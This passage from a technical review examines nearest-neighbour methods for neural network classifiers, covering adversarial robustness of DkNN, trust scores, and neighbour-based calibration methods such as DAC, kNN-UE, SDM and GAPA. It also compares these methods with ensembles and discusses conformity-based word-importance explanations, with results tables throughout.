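Here δ is the alteration, ε is its maximum size and L is the classification loss. The inner maximization finds the attacker's best alteration, which training can only approximate.

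In a second paper from 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner combined adversarial training with a neighbour search in a single layer. They measured the average Euclidean length of the alteration needed to change a prediction, so higher is better:

| Network | Softmax | Neighbour search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.47 | 2.11 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.91 | 3.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.21 | 0.14 |
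| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 1.24 | 2.30 |

On CIFAR-10, the neighbour search made the ordinary network easier to fool and the adversarially trained one harder to fool. The search therefore seems to help only if the representations are already fairly stable, at least on images more complex than digits. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from about 93% to 80%, and adding the neighbour search changed that accuracy by only about a point.

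The comparison may favour lookup because Sitawarin and Wagner used different attacks on the two classifiers, and an attack on a neighbour vote can easily miss the smallest alteration that works. This happened with one of their MNIST networks, which they had trained against changes limited per pixel. It looked very robust until a slower attack that uses only the predicted labels found much smaller alterations on the first hundred digits, with an average length of about 2.0.

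A proof avoids this problem because it covers every possible attack. Sitawarin and Wagner give one for a classifier that uses only the single nearest neighbour, in a network that never increases the distance between two inputs. Let m be the distance to the nearest example of any wrong class minus the distance to the nearest example of the correct class. An alteration of length ‖δ‖ changes each of these distances by at most ‖δ‖, so it can reduce m by at most 2‖δ‖. The prediction is therefore safe if

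‖δ‖ < m/2

For example, if the nearest 7 is 1.0 away and the nearest other digit is 2.2 away, no alteration shorter than 0.6 can change the prediction from 7. Using the first layer of such a network, Sitawarin and Wagner could guarantee the predictions for 80% of MNIST test digits against alterations shorter than 0.5, but only 36% against alterations shorter than 1. Using the layer with the most compressed representation, they could guarantee only 27% against alterations shorter than 0.5. They had no comparable bound for a vote among 75 neighbours.

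### Testing the combination

*Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (Wang, Chen and Hero, 2021) applies lookup to two late layers of adversarially trained networks and adds a second store containing altered versions of the training images. At each layer, the method takes a vote from each store and gives more weight to the store with the closer neighbours.

They tested CIFAR-10 images with each pixel altered by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, which is about 3% of the range:

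| Classifier | Unaltered images (%) | Altered images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax | 92.24 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary network, DkNN | 91.78 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial training, softmax | 85.56 | 31.62 |
| Adversarial training, lookup in the normal store | 79.90 | 46.66 |
| Adversarial training, lookup in both stores | 78.44 | 50.48 |

DkNN alone was no better than softmax. Most of the improvement came from adversarial training, and the second store added about 4 points. With the second store but no adversarial training, accuracy on altered images was only 13.1%. The full method also misclassified more than a fifth of the unaltered images, compared with about a twelfth for DkNN.

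The attack in these tests increased the network's own classification loss and did not target the neighbour vote. Members of the same group later developed an attack that does. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, tested it on a DkNN with five neighbours in a similar adversarially trained network. They compared it with Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack, again with a limit of 8 brightness levels. They also used the new attack during training, as a defence. The table shows accuracy on altered images:

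| Layers searched | 2019 attack (%) | New attack (%) | New attack, after training against it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third block | 60.7 | 35.1 | 42.7 |
| Fourth block | 50.8 | 36.7 | 43.6 |
| Both blocks | 54.9 | 41.0 | 45.9 |

The 2019 attack had shown that the original test was weak, but it also greatly overestimated accuracy here. With softmax, the same adversarially trained network was 31.7% accurate under a standard attack on its loss, and 40.4% accurate after the new training. Lookup therefore still seems to help a little, but each method was tested with a different attack, so the true differences may be smaller.

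Keeping the settings secret would not have helped much. An attacker who did not know whether DkNN searched the third block or the fourth could target both, which left accuracy at 38.6% or 37.1%. The new attack tended to fail on images whose neighbours agreed most before any alteration. All 50 neighbours agreed for 87% of the images on which it failed, compared with 23% of those on which it succeeded.

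### Current standards of evidence

Many defences have looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an early study in which attackers evaded all ten detection methods tested, and a later one in which attacks broke all thirteen defences tested, which dated from 2018 to 2020. It concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a convincing evaluation must include strong attacks adapted to the defence.

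Researchers often start robustness tests with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its variety, fixed settings and automatic checks that the attacks have finished improving. Three of the attacks follow gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, works without them. A hard neighbour vote has no useful gradients, so applying AutoAttack to DkNN without adapting it could make DkNN look much more robust than it is.

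RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under attack. In April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of images altered by up to 8 brightness levels. The leading models all use adversarial training, often with millions of synthetic images, and none of the listed models is a DkNN. Two defences that try to cluster the hidden representations and to restrict the space they occupy, respectively, scored 0.00% and 0.28% under attack, so well-separated classes do not by themselves protect a network.

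*RobustBench* invites results from adapted attacks for its leaderboard, because developers might otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack. A separate column shows the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. For one model, this lowered the accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%.

Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that CIFAR-10 models that are robust under this kind of pixel limit classify 82% to 94% of such images correctly, compared with 99.44% for its ordinary reference model.

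Distance-based classification can still improve the accuracy of the best adversarially trained networks on altered images. Kai Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the final step of several such networks with the distance to one prototype per class. Each prototype combines the class's average over the training data with its average over the current batch of images, using the original classifier's predictions to assign those images to classes. For the strongest CIFAR-10 network, accuracy on altered images rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The gain did not come from distance alone, since on ImageNet plain distances to class averages lowered accuracy on altered images from 58.3% to 55.1%.

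Grouping images by their predicted labels involves discrete choices, which make this method difficult to attack, much as they do a neighbour vote. Wang therefore attacked the original classifier and a smooth version of the method, tested the resulting images on the method itself, and also ran Square Attack. The reported accuracy is the lowest under any of these attacks. This makes the result more credible than the 2018 results for DkNN, although the gain of about two points could disappear under a better attack.

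Designing an attack for a particular defence used to require an expert. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do it unaided in *AutoAdvExBench*. Their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defences written as exercises and 37% of those from real research. AI models have become much more capable since, so developers of new neighbour-based defences should expect attacks designed for them, even from people with little expertise.

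## Correcting softmax with neighbours instead of replacing it

On large image models, a vote among neighbours is usually a little less accurate than the network's own prediction. Several methods therefore keep the prediction and use the neighbours only to judge or adjust its confidence. Sun and colleagues do this for unfamiliar inputs, using the distance to the k-th neighbour. Other methods also try to detect mistakes on familiar inputs, and most of them use the neighbours to compute a corrected probability.

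### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare an input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. They first remove outliers. Within each class, they measure every training example's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 10, and discard a chosen share of the examples with the largest distances. Otherwise a single mislabelled example could make a class look close. The score is then

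trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

Each distance is measured to the nearest remaining example of the class. If the nearest other class is 3 away and the predicted class is 1 away, the score is 3 and the prediction looks safe. If the distances are 100 and 98, the score is 1.02, so the two classes are almost equally plausible. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one. The score has no upper limit and is not a probability, so users need held-out examples to choose a threshold.

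An input with distances of 100 and 98 gets a low score because the two distances are nearly equal, not because it may be very far from the training data. As in CONFINE, taking the ratio removes the overall scale of the distances, so the trust score can flag an ambiguous input but may approve an unfamiliar one that lies well beyond one of the classes.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough training data, a sufficiently high trust score means that the network agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable label given the true distribution of the data. A sufficiently low score means that it disagrees. The theorem doesn't cover scores near 1, and it doesn't guarantee that a trusted prediction is correct. If 60% of patients with certain test results have one disease and 40% have another, the Bayes-optimal classifier always names the first and is wrong 40%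 of the time. The proof also assumes that a class is more probable whenever it is closer by a large enough ratio, so it assumes a good part of what a user would want to know.

On five small tabular datasets, the trust score was consistently better than the classifiers' own confidence at identifying right and wrong predictions. The advantage shrank as a network became more accurate. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 it offered little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. They conclude that the method suits low- to medium-dimensional data. In high-dimensional spaces, distances to different classes tend to be similar, so the ratios tend to be close to 1. But reducing the representations to 20 numbers didn't solve the problem. Another likely reason for the weak image results is that the softmax probabilities come from the same late representations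 and already contain much of the same information.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, got better results for the trust score on images. They also introduced NeighborAgg, which learns how to combine neighbours with softmax probabilities. For each class, NeighborAgg finds the K nearest training examples and converts each distance to exp(−distance). A small network, trained on held-out examples, takes these values and the softmax probabilities and outputs a new probability for the predicted label. The table shows the AUROC for separating correct predictions from wrong ones. The last three datasets are tabular, and their results are for a small fully connected network:

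| Dataset | Softmax confidence (%) | Trust score (%) | NeighborAgg (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.5 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Clothing | 91.3 | 91.3 | 91.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.7 | 87.0 | 87.5 |
| Letter recognition | 90.7 | 88.5 | 95.0 |
| Satellite measurements | 84.4 | 88.1 | 91.8 |
| Credit card defaults | 69.0 | 60.2 | 69.7 |

The trust score probably had a large advantage on MNIST because the network was weak. Another score in the comparison ranked correct predictions above wrong ones 76% of the time, but its average precision for correct predictions was only 96.9%. That would hardly be possible with a network as accurate as the one Jiang and colleagues used, which classified 99.07% of digits correctly.

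On credit card defaults, no score does well, so the classes probably overlap heavily. The nearest example's label would then be nearly random, and the trust score is affected most. NeighborAgg can adapt by relying more on the softmax. On the satellite data, Xiong and colleagues found a correlation of −0.90 between the weight it gave to a class's neighbours and the weight it gave to that class's softmax probability. NeighborAgg also retains the overall distance, since every exp(−distance) is close to zero far from the data. But it trains only on familiar examples, so nothing ensures that it will give low confidence for such values.

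### A temperature for each input

Temperature scaling divides the class scores by the same number for every input. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, choose a different number for each input, based on its distance from the training data. Their method, density-aware calibration (DAC), measures the k-th neighbour distance s at several layers and combines these distances:

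S(x) = w_0 + w_1 s_1 + … + w_L s_L

DAC divides every class score by S(x) before applying softmax, which lowers confidence on distant inputs but leaves the predicted label unchanged. It learns the layer weights w_1 to w_L from held-out familiar examples. These weights can't be negative, so a larger distance never raises confidence. The corrected scores can then go through temperature scaling or another calibration method.

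For example, take a single layer with w_0 = 1 and w_1 = 4, and an input with class scores of 10, 5 and 0. If the input's k-th nearest neighbour is 0.25 away, S is 2 and the softmax confidence is 0.92. If the neighbour is 1 away, S is 5 and the confidence is 0.67.

DAC can lower confidence only by a limited amount because it scales all representations to length one. No distance can exceed 2, so S can't exceed w_0 + 2(w_1 + … + w_L). Hein and colleagues' result on ReLU networks therefore still applies, and confidence approaches 1 far enough from the training data. DAC also doesn't use the neighbours' labels, so it can't distinguish an input surrounded by one class from an input on the boundary between two.

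Tomani and colleagues tested DAC on images with 18 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, each at five levels of severity. The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points, averaged from clean images to the most corrupted ones:

| Training data and network | No calibration | Temperature scaling | DAC, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
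| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 34.4 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-169 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet, Xception | 30.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| ImageNet, BiT-M | 11.7 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Adding DAC to temperature scaling reduced calibration error for all twelve networks tested, though by at most 0.03 points for two of them. But with a method that learns a more flexible correction of the scores, adding DAC raised the error of one CIFAR-100 network from 11.0 to 15.0. The transformer, ViT-B, was about as well calibrated with no correction, although the best combination with DAC reduced its error to 3.3.

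DAC gave most of the weight to a few layers, and never to the layer of class scores, which is the only layer ordinary calibration methods use. Searching every layer was not necessarily better than searching a selection, which Tomani and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

DAC helps much less with detecting new classes. On photographs of 200 kinds of object outside ImageNet's classes, it raised the AUROC of the DenseNet's temperature-scaled confidence only from 84.9% to 85.5%. DAC can learn from familiar examples how errors increase with distance, but those examples include no new classes.

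### Adding the neighbours' labels

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, point out that an input can be close to many training examples whose labels contradict the prediction. A method that uses only distance would trust that prediction. Their method, kNN-UE, finds the K nearest training examples in the last layer and multiplies every class score by

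W = (α/K) Σ_k exp(−d_k/τ) + λ(m/K + b)

Here d_k is the distance to the k-th neighbour and m is the number of neighbours with the predicted label. Held-out examples determine α, τ, λ and b. A smaller W brings the probabilities closer together, and at W = 0 they are all equal.

The effect is easiest to see in an example with K = 32 and two classes whose scores are 3 and 0. The parameters are those of the paper's own illustration, α = 0.5, τ = 1, λ = 0.5 and b = 0.1, and all the neighbours are equally far away:

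| Neighbours | Distance term | Label term | W | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 agree, 0.5 away | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Only 8 agree, 0.5 away | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| All 32 agree, 5 away | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Disagreement lowers the confidence from 0.93 to 0.81, which distance alone would not do. But because the method adds the two terms, unanimous neighbours keep W at 0.55 or higher no matter how far away they are. This is a milder form of DkNN's problem with distant neighbours that agree. (The parameter b can also be negative. If that made W negative, the order of the classes would reverse, so the predicted label is safe only while W stays positive.)

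Hashimoto and colleagues tested kNN-UE with versions of the DeBERTa language model on three kinds of task: judging sentiment, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and finding names in text. The sentiment classifier was trained on film reviews and also tested on restaurant reviews. The model that compared sentences was trained on the MNLI dataset and also tested on SNLI, a similar dataset from a different source. Each cell below gives the calibration error in percentage points, then a measure of selective prediction, which is how much worse the score is than a perfect one at rejecting wrong predictions first. Lower is better for both. MC dropout, an established alternative, runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and averages the results.

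| Method | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 4.42 / 10.60 | 4.69 / 11.84 | 8.36 / 31.29 | 9.77 / 37.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.10 / 11.36 | 5.10 / 12.91 | 2.73 / 31.24 | 3.92 / 38.40 |
| MC dropout | 4.28 / 9.17 | 4.33 / 10.01 | 8.13 / 32.31 | 9.62 / 37.19 |
| DAC | 1.51 / 12.72 | 2.35 / 14.26 | 1.42 / 33.89 | 2.27 / 40.23 |
| kNN-UE without labels | 1.33 / 9.36 | 2.23 / 10.97 | 1.28 / 30.22 | 2.12 / 37.33 |
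| kNN-UE | 0.95 / 7.97 | 1.45 / 9.92 | 1.41 / 23.83 | 1.80 / 34.97 |

DAC calibrated well, but in all four tests it was worse than plain softmax at selecting which predictions to reject. Adding labels to kNN-UE improved selection in all four tests and calibration in three. On restaurant reviews, the labels lowered average confidence from 0.82 to 0.72 for wrong predictions, but only from 0.95 to 0.93 for correct ones.

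The comparison may be unfair to DAC. Hashimoto and colleagues searched every layer because they believed that more layers improve DAC, but Tomani and colleagues found no consistent benefit from doing so.

Labels helped less with finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. They improved calibration but worsened selection in all three kinds of text tested. On broadcast news, for example, the selection measure rose from 17.6 to 20.1 (lower is better). Hashimoto and colleagues suspect the cause is uneven class sizes or the number of classes. That would fit DkNN's difficulty with rare classes.

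Telling film reviews from restaurant reviews remained difficult. The AUROC was 63.2% with softmax confidence, 64.7% with DAC and 71.1% with kNN-UE.

### Similarity, distance and magnitude

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, multiplies the signals instead of adding them. The method, SDM, uses three quantities:

- Similarity, q, counts matching neighbours. Starting from the nearest training example, SDM counts how many in a row have the predicted label, both as their true label and as the model's own prediction for them. The count stops at the first exception.
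- Distance, d, lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of calibration examples that are further from their nearest training example than the input is. SDM computes this share separately for each class and uses the smallest value.
- Magnitude is the usual class score, z.

Softmax raises the number e to the power of each class score. SDM uses a different base and exponent:

p_i = (2 + q)^(d·z_i) / Σ_c (2 + q)^(d·z_c)

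This is the same as multiplying the class scores by d·ln(2 + q) before an ordinary softmax. Suppose there are two classes and the first scores 1 higher. With q = 98 and d = 1, the odds are 100 to 1 and the confidence is 0.99. With no matching neighbours and d still 1, the odds fall to 2 to 1 and the confidence to 0.67. If q is 98 but d is only 0.1, the confidence is 0.61. At d = 0 it is 0.5, however large the scores and however many neighbours agree. Unlike DAC and kNN-UE, SDM therefore has no floor that keeps a distant input's confidence up.

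SDM's distance rule is likely to make it reject many familiar inputs. If the largest calibration distance is 1 for cats and 3 for dogs, any input more than 1 away has d = 0, even if it is a typical dog. Like credibility, d also ranks an input against held-out examples, so it can fall anywhere from 0 to 1 even for ordinary inputs.

SDM also differs from the other corrections by training a new output layer, called an adaptor, on top of the frozen model, so its prediction can differ from the original model's. Under a further rule, SDM accepts a prediction only if q is large enough and the SDM probability is above a threshold for the predicted class. It uses the calibration set to search for limits that keep accuracy at 95% or more for each class. If it finds none, it rejects every prediction.

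Schmaltz tested SDM with two language models, Phi-3.5 (3.8 billion parameters) and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. The sentiment classifiers were trained on film reviews and also tested on social media posts. In another test, classifiers trained on statements from templates had to judge whether 245 statements written by a language model were true or false. The table shows the accuracy of the admitted predictions and the approximate share admitted. The softmax methods admitted predictions with a probability of at least 0.95.

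| Model and test | Softmax: accuracy / admitted (%) | Temperature scaling (%) | Adaptor with softmax (%) | SDM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, film reviews | 93 / 98 | 95 / 90 | 99 / 84 | 99 / 68 |
| Mixtral, film reviews | 93 / 100 | 94 / 98 | 99 / 88 | 99 / 74 |
| Phi-3.5, social media | 78 / 96 | 84 / 79 | 85 / 10 | 100 / under 2 |
| Mixtral, social media | 68 / 99 | 71 / 90 | 87 / 9 | 95 / 2 |
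| Phi-3.5, statements | 84 / 97 | 88 / 75 | 87 / 41 | 100 / 12 |
| Mixtral, statements | 73 / 100 | 75 / 93 | 89 / 42 | none admitted |

SDM kept its accuracy on the unfamiliar data by rejecting nearly every prediction, while the softmax methods fell well below 95%. On film reviews, it was no more accurate than the adaptor with softmax but admitted far fewer predictions. Its perfect score on statements comes from about 29 predictions, all for true statements. A method with a real accuracy of 95% would get all 29 right about 23% of the time.

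The comparison also doesn't show which score ranks predictions best, because each method admitted a different share of them. With Mixtral on social media, a Bayesian output layer admitted about 12% of the posts, roughly six times as many as SDM, and was 96% accurate on them. But only 79% of the posts it labelled negative were negative, while SDM was about 95% accurate for both positive and negative predictions. This difference matters if one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other.

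### Variance from stored activations

GAPA, the method of Bergna and colleagues that turns closeness to stored activations into a variance, is based on Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process describes an unknown function by an expected value and a variance at every point, and the variance shrinks near points where the function's value is known. GAPA applies this to the activation functions inside a trained network. It uses the activation function itself as the expected value, so the known values match the expected value exactly and leave it unchanged.

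The variance depends on the stored activations nearest to the input's. With just one neighbour at distance r, and leaving out a tiny term for numerical stability, it is

variance = c² [1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)]

where c² is the largest possible variance and ℓ is a typical distance in the training data. The variance is 0 at a stored point, 63% of the maximum at r = ℓ and 98% at r = 2ℓ. With K neighbours, the calculation involves a K × K matrix that accounts for how close the neighbours are to one another. GAPA then passes the variance through the remaining layers, so that each class score μ_c ends up with its own variance v_c. It replaces the score with

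μ_c / √(1 + πv_c/8)

and applies softmax. With scores of 4 and 0, the confidence is 0.98 if there is no variance and 0.79 if the variance is 20.

Bergna and colleagues say that GAPA preserves the network's predictions. It does preserve the scores μ_c, but the adjusted probabilities can favour a different class. For example, if two classes have scores of 3 and 2.5 with variances of 5 and 0, their adjusted scores are 1.74 and 2.5, so the second class becomes more probable. In practice, accuracy on MNIST and on clothing images stayed the same.

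GAPA uses no labels, which makes it easy to add to an existing model. Without labels, however, only the softmax part of the calculation can reveal an ambiguous input.

On MNIST, increasing the number of neighbours from one to 500 cut GAPA's calibration error from about 0.062 to 0.015, but increased the test time from about 2.1 milliseconds to 16. Even with 500 neighbours, GAPA was less well calibrated than the plain network it was correcting, which had an error of 0.005. Bergna and colleagues prove that using fewer stored points never reduces the variance. Using a single neighbour therefore overstates the uncertainty, and probably makes an accurate network too hesitant. Using more neighbours removes some of this excess.

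GAPA is more useful for unfamiliar inputs. For a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, it raised AUROC from 92.4% to 95.3%. The best method in that comparison, a Bayesian approximation of the network's weights, reached 96.0% but took 364 seconds, compared with 3.3 for GAPA. Bergna and colleagues also added GAPA to the language model LLaMA-3.2-3B to tell Wikipedia text from general web text. With about 1,000 or more stored points, it did better than any single temperature, even one chosen on the test data.

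### Cost and the two causes of uncertainty

Detecting ambiguous inputs requires different evidence from detecting unfamiliar ones, and most of these methods are better at one than the other. All of them need stored representations of the training data, or averages of those representations.

| Method | Ambiguous input | Unfamiliar input | Work for each new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | Low score if two classes are about equally close | Missed if one class is much closer than the rest | A search within each class |
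| DAC | Visible only in the softmax scores | Lower confidence, down to a limit | A search at several layers |
| kNN-UE | Lower confidence if the neighbours' labels disagree | Lower confidence, but agreement limits the fall | One search |
| SDM | Lower confidence if a close neighbour has another label | Equal probabilities beyond the calibration distances | One search and a new output layer |
| GAPA | Visible only in the softmax scores | Lower confidence, down to a limit | A search and a small matrix calculation |

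Like softmax confidence, a single corrected probability doesn't show which cause lowered it. If a system needs this distinction, it should report the distance and the label agreement separately. SDM and kNN-UE already compute both.

The number of searches largely determines the running time. On the MNLI test set, Hashimoto and colleagues measured 8.4 seconds for plain softmax, 9.1 for kNN-UE, 158 for MC dropout and 785 for DAC using every layer. DAC using a few selected layers would be much faster. Finding names in text requires a search for every word, and kNN-UE took 5.0 seconds on that task, compared with 2.5 for softmax.

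Approximate search reduced the 5.0 seconds to 3.3. It returned only 19% of the true nearest neighbours, yet the calibration error rose only from 1.78 to 1.92 points. When the vectors were also shortened, the search found just 0.02% of the true neighbours, and the error was still only 2.14 points. The neighbours it returned instead must have been similar enough in distance and label to work nearly as well. This makes approximate search useful for large stores, but unsuitable for a system that shows people the neighbours as evidence.

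The methods also differ in how much work they take to set up. DAC and kNN-UE fit a few parameters, and GAPA calculates its parameters directly from the stored activations. SDM takes the most work, because it trains the adaptor and finds every training example's neighbours again after each pass through the data.

### Comparison with ensembles

An ensemble trains several networks separately and averages their probabilities. The networks' predictions tend to differ more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so the differences between them measure epistemic uncertainty without requiring stored data. However, each additional network increases the computation needed for both training and prediction.

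Direct comparisons between ensembles and neighbour-based corrections are scarce. Hashimoto and colleagues tested only MC dropout, which imitates an ensemble with a single network. Bergna and colleagues included a real ensemble in their tests of small networks trained on MNIST or on clothing. The unfamiliar images for each network came from the other dataset, and the score was the entropy of the probabilities:

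| Method | MNIST: calibration error / AUROC | Clothing: calibration error / AUROC | Test time on MNIST (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.005 / 91.9% | 0.007 / 84.6% | 1.24 |
| MC dropout | 0.009 / 92.3% | 0.009 / 85.0% | 4.3 |
| Ensemble | 0.038 / 93.6% | 0.041 / 86.3% | 11.9 |
| GAPA | 0.016 / 96.3% | 0.009 / 94.1% | 2.05 |

GAPA detected unfamiliar images better than the ensemble and took about a sixth of the time. But that comparison used entropy to score the ensemble, which mixes ambiguity in the image with disagreement among the networks. A score that isolates disagreement raised the ensemble's AUROC to 96.2% on MNIST and 93.8% on clothing, still below GAPA's 97.6% and 99.3%.

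GAPA's advantage is less certain because the paper's appendix gives different numbers for what appear to be the same tests. There, GAPA's calibration error on MNIST is 0.049, worse than the ensemble's 0.038, and the ensemble's disagreement score on clothing is 98.3%, only one point below GAPA's.

Bergna and colleagues also compared GAPA with the ensemble at predicting quantities, using data on flights, songs and taxi rides. GAPA gave the true values a higher likelihood on all three datasets. On a second measure, which is less sensitive to extreme errors, GAPA was better on flights and songs, but the ensemble was clearly better on taxi rides, with an error of 3.38 compared with GAPA's 4.04.

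These tests leave out large networks, for which an alternative that needs less compute than an ensemble would be most valuable. It is rarely practical to train several copies of a large language model, but it is practical to add a neighbour search to an existing one. The choice is less clear for a small medical classifier, because a hospital can easily train and run five small networks, and it can share an ensemble without including a record for every patient in the training data.

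## Neighbours as explanations and as a measure of word importance

The neighbours can also help explain a prediction. Papernot and McDaniel show them to the user as evidence, and Wallace and colleagues use them to measure how much each word contributed. Measuring word importance also tests the lookup. If agreement among the neighbours reflects real support for a label, it should fall when a decisive word is removed and hardly change when an irrelevant one is.

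### Removing one word at a time

A common way to find the words behind a classification is to delete each word in turn and see how far the classifier's confidence falls. For a text x with predicted label y, the importance of word w_i is

g(w_i) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without w_i)

Here f is usually the softmax probability of y. The value is positive if the word supported the prediction and negative if it counted against it. Wallace and colleagues object that softmax confidence can stay high even for meaningless fragments of text, so it is a poor measure of a deleted word's importance. They use conformity as f instead, and measure how far the share of neighbours with label y falls when the word is deleted.

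Their LSTM has five searched layers with 75 neighbours each, or 375 in total. Suppose it classifies "a warm and funny film" as positive, with these invented figures:

| Word removed | Positive neighbours | Drop in conformity | Softmax confidence | Drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | – | 0.980 | – |
| funny | 300 | 0.16 | 0.900 | 0.080 |
| warm | 330 | 0.08 | 0.940 | 0.040 |
| film | 360 | 0 | 0.970 | 0.010 |
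| a | 360 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.005 |
| and | 360 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.005 |

Wallace and colleagues divide each word's importance by the total for the sentence and count a word as highlighted if the result is at least 0.05. With conformity, "funny" gets 0.67, "warm" gets 0.33, and the other words get 0. With softmax, "funny" gets 0.57, "warm" 0.29 and "film" 0.07, so "film" is highlighted too. The conformity version takes much more computation, because a 20-word sentence requires 21 runs of the network and 105 neighbour searches.

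### Results on film reviews

Wallace and colleagues compared the two scores on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. They also tested a gradient method, which uses one calculation to estimate the effect of deleting each word. The test sentences had 20.23 words on average.

| Score | Words highlighted per sentence | Average rank of "terribly" (1 = most negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 3.65 | 7.9 |
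| Softmax confidence | 5.79 | 1.68 |
| Gradient | 5.32 | 1.1 |

The last column comes from a separate experiment. In "talented and terribly charismatic", both softmax confidence and the gradient treated "terribly" as negative, although it strengthens the praise. To test whether this was a general pattern, Wallace and colleagues made 66 examples from positive reviews containing "great" by replacing that word with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive" and putting "terribly" in front. Softmax and the gradient nearly always ranked "terribly" as the most negative word or close to it, but conformity did not.

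In a 20-word sentence, a word ranked at random would have an average rank of 10.5, so a rank of 7.9 for "terribly" suggests that the word had little effect on conformity, not that it counted as praise. An explanation can also look more sensible without being more accurate. If deleting "terribly" raises the softmax probability of "positive", the softmax classifier does treat the word as negative, and its developer would want to know that. Conformity explains the decision of a different classifier, the neighbours' vote.

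### Fewer words or a coarser score?

Wallace and colleagues regard the shorter highlights as clearer. Conformity can change only in steps, so it might miss small effects, but this probably doesn't explain much of the difference. With 375 neighbours, changing one neighbour moves conformity by one step, about 0.27 percentage points. In the invented example, the deletions change 90 neighbours in total, and a word needs to change five of them to reach the threshold. The steps matter more when few neighbours change. If all the deletions together changed only four neighbours, a word that changed one would get a quarter of the total.

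A likelier cause is that a small change to the input often leaves the neighbours' vote unchanged, which is also why simple attacks on DkNN fail. Deleting a minor word from a clearly positive review may therefore not affect conformity at all, whereas softmax confidence changes with almost any edit. Ignoring these small changes in confidence is helpful if they are noise, but not if they reflect weak evidence, and counting highlighted words doesn't show which they are.

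A fairer comparison would raise the softmax threshold until the softmax method also highlighted 3.65 words per sentence, then check both sets of words against those that people had marked as important. Wallace and colleagues do not report this comparison, nor do they report how often deleting the highlighted words changes the prediction, which would be another way to compare the methods.

### Words that give the answer away

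The results on SNLI are better evidence for conformity, because they use the ranking of the words by importance and don't depend on a threshold. Each SNLI example has a premise and a hypothesis, and the classifier must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Some words in the hypothesis are strongly associated with one label, so a classifier that never sees the premise can do considerably better than one that always chooses the most common label.

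For each label, Wallace and colleagues took the five words that earlier research had found most revealing. They then ranked each word's importance in the hypotheses that contained it, with 1 as the most important:

| Word | Label | Average rank with conformity | Average rank with softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | Contradiction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| no | Contradiction | 2.53 | 5.74 |
| tall | Neither | 1.09 | 2.61 |

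Conformity ranked 14 of the 15 words as more important than softmax did, and the two tied on "nobody". A coarser score would not produce this result just by missing small effects.

The method can also help diagnose individual mistakes. In one example, the premise describes a man in a blue shirt and the hypothesis is "a man is wearing a black shirt". The network wrongly classified the hypothesis as following from the premise. Conformity gave high importance to "wearing" rather than to the colour, which suggests that the network had learned to associate "wearing" with entailment.

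However, high importance alone doesn't prove that a network is using a shortcut. "Nobody" often does make a hypothesis contradict its premise, and "tall" may be good evidence for "neither" when the premise doesn't mention height. Wallace and colleagues also tested words that were already suspected. They suggest the method could uncover unknown biases, which is plausible, but a developer would still have to work out which important words are legitimate evidence.

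### Where the word scores fail

When several words carry the same message, conformity may give no word much importance. If a review praises a film in four different ways, deleting one leaves three, and the neighbours remain positive. Deleting words in pairs would catch some of these cases, but a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs to test.

Wallace and colleagues say their method has "significantly higher precision, but slightly lower recall" than methods based on softmax confidence, meaning that it highlights fewer irrelevant words but misses a few more relevant ones. They had no reference set of correct highlights, so they could not calculate either figure. They relied largely on reading examples because the field had no standard measure.

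They also checked whether better calibration would fix the softmax highlights, but temperature scaling left them much the same. With only two classes, as in SST, it cannot change how the words rank in importance, because the probability of "positive" rises with the gap between the two class scores at any temperature.

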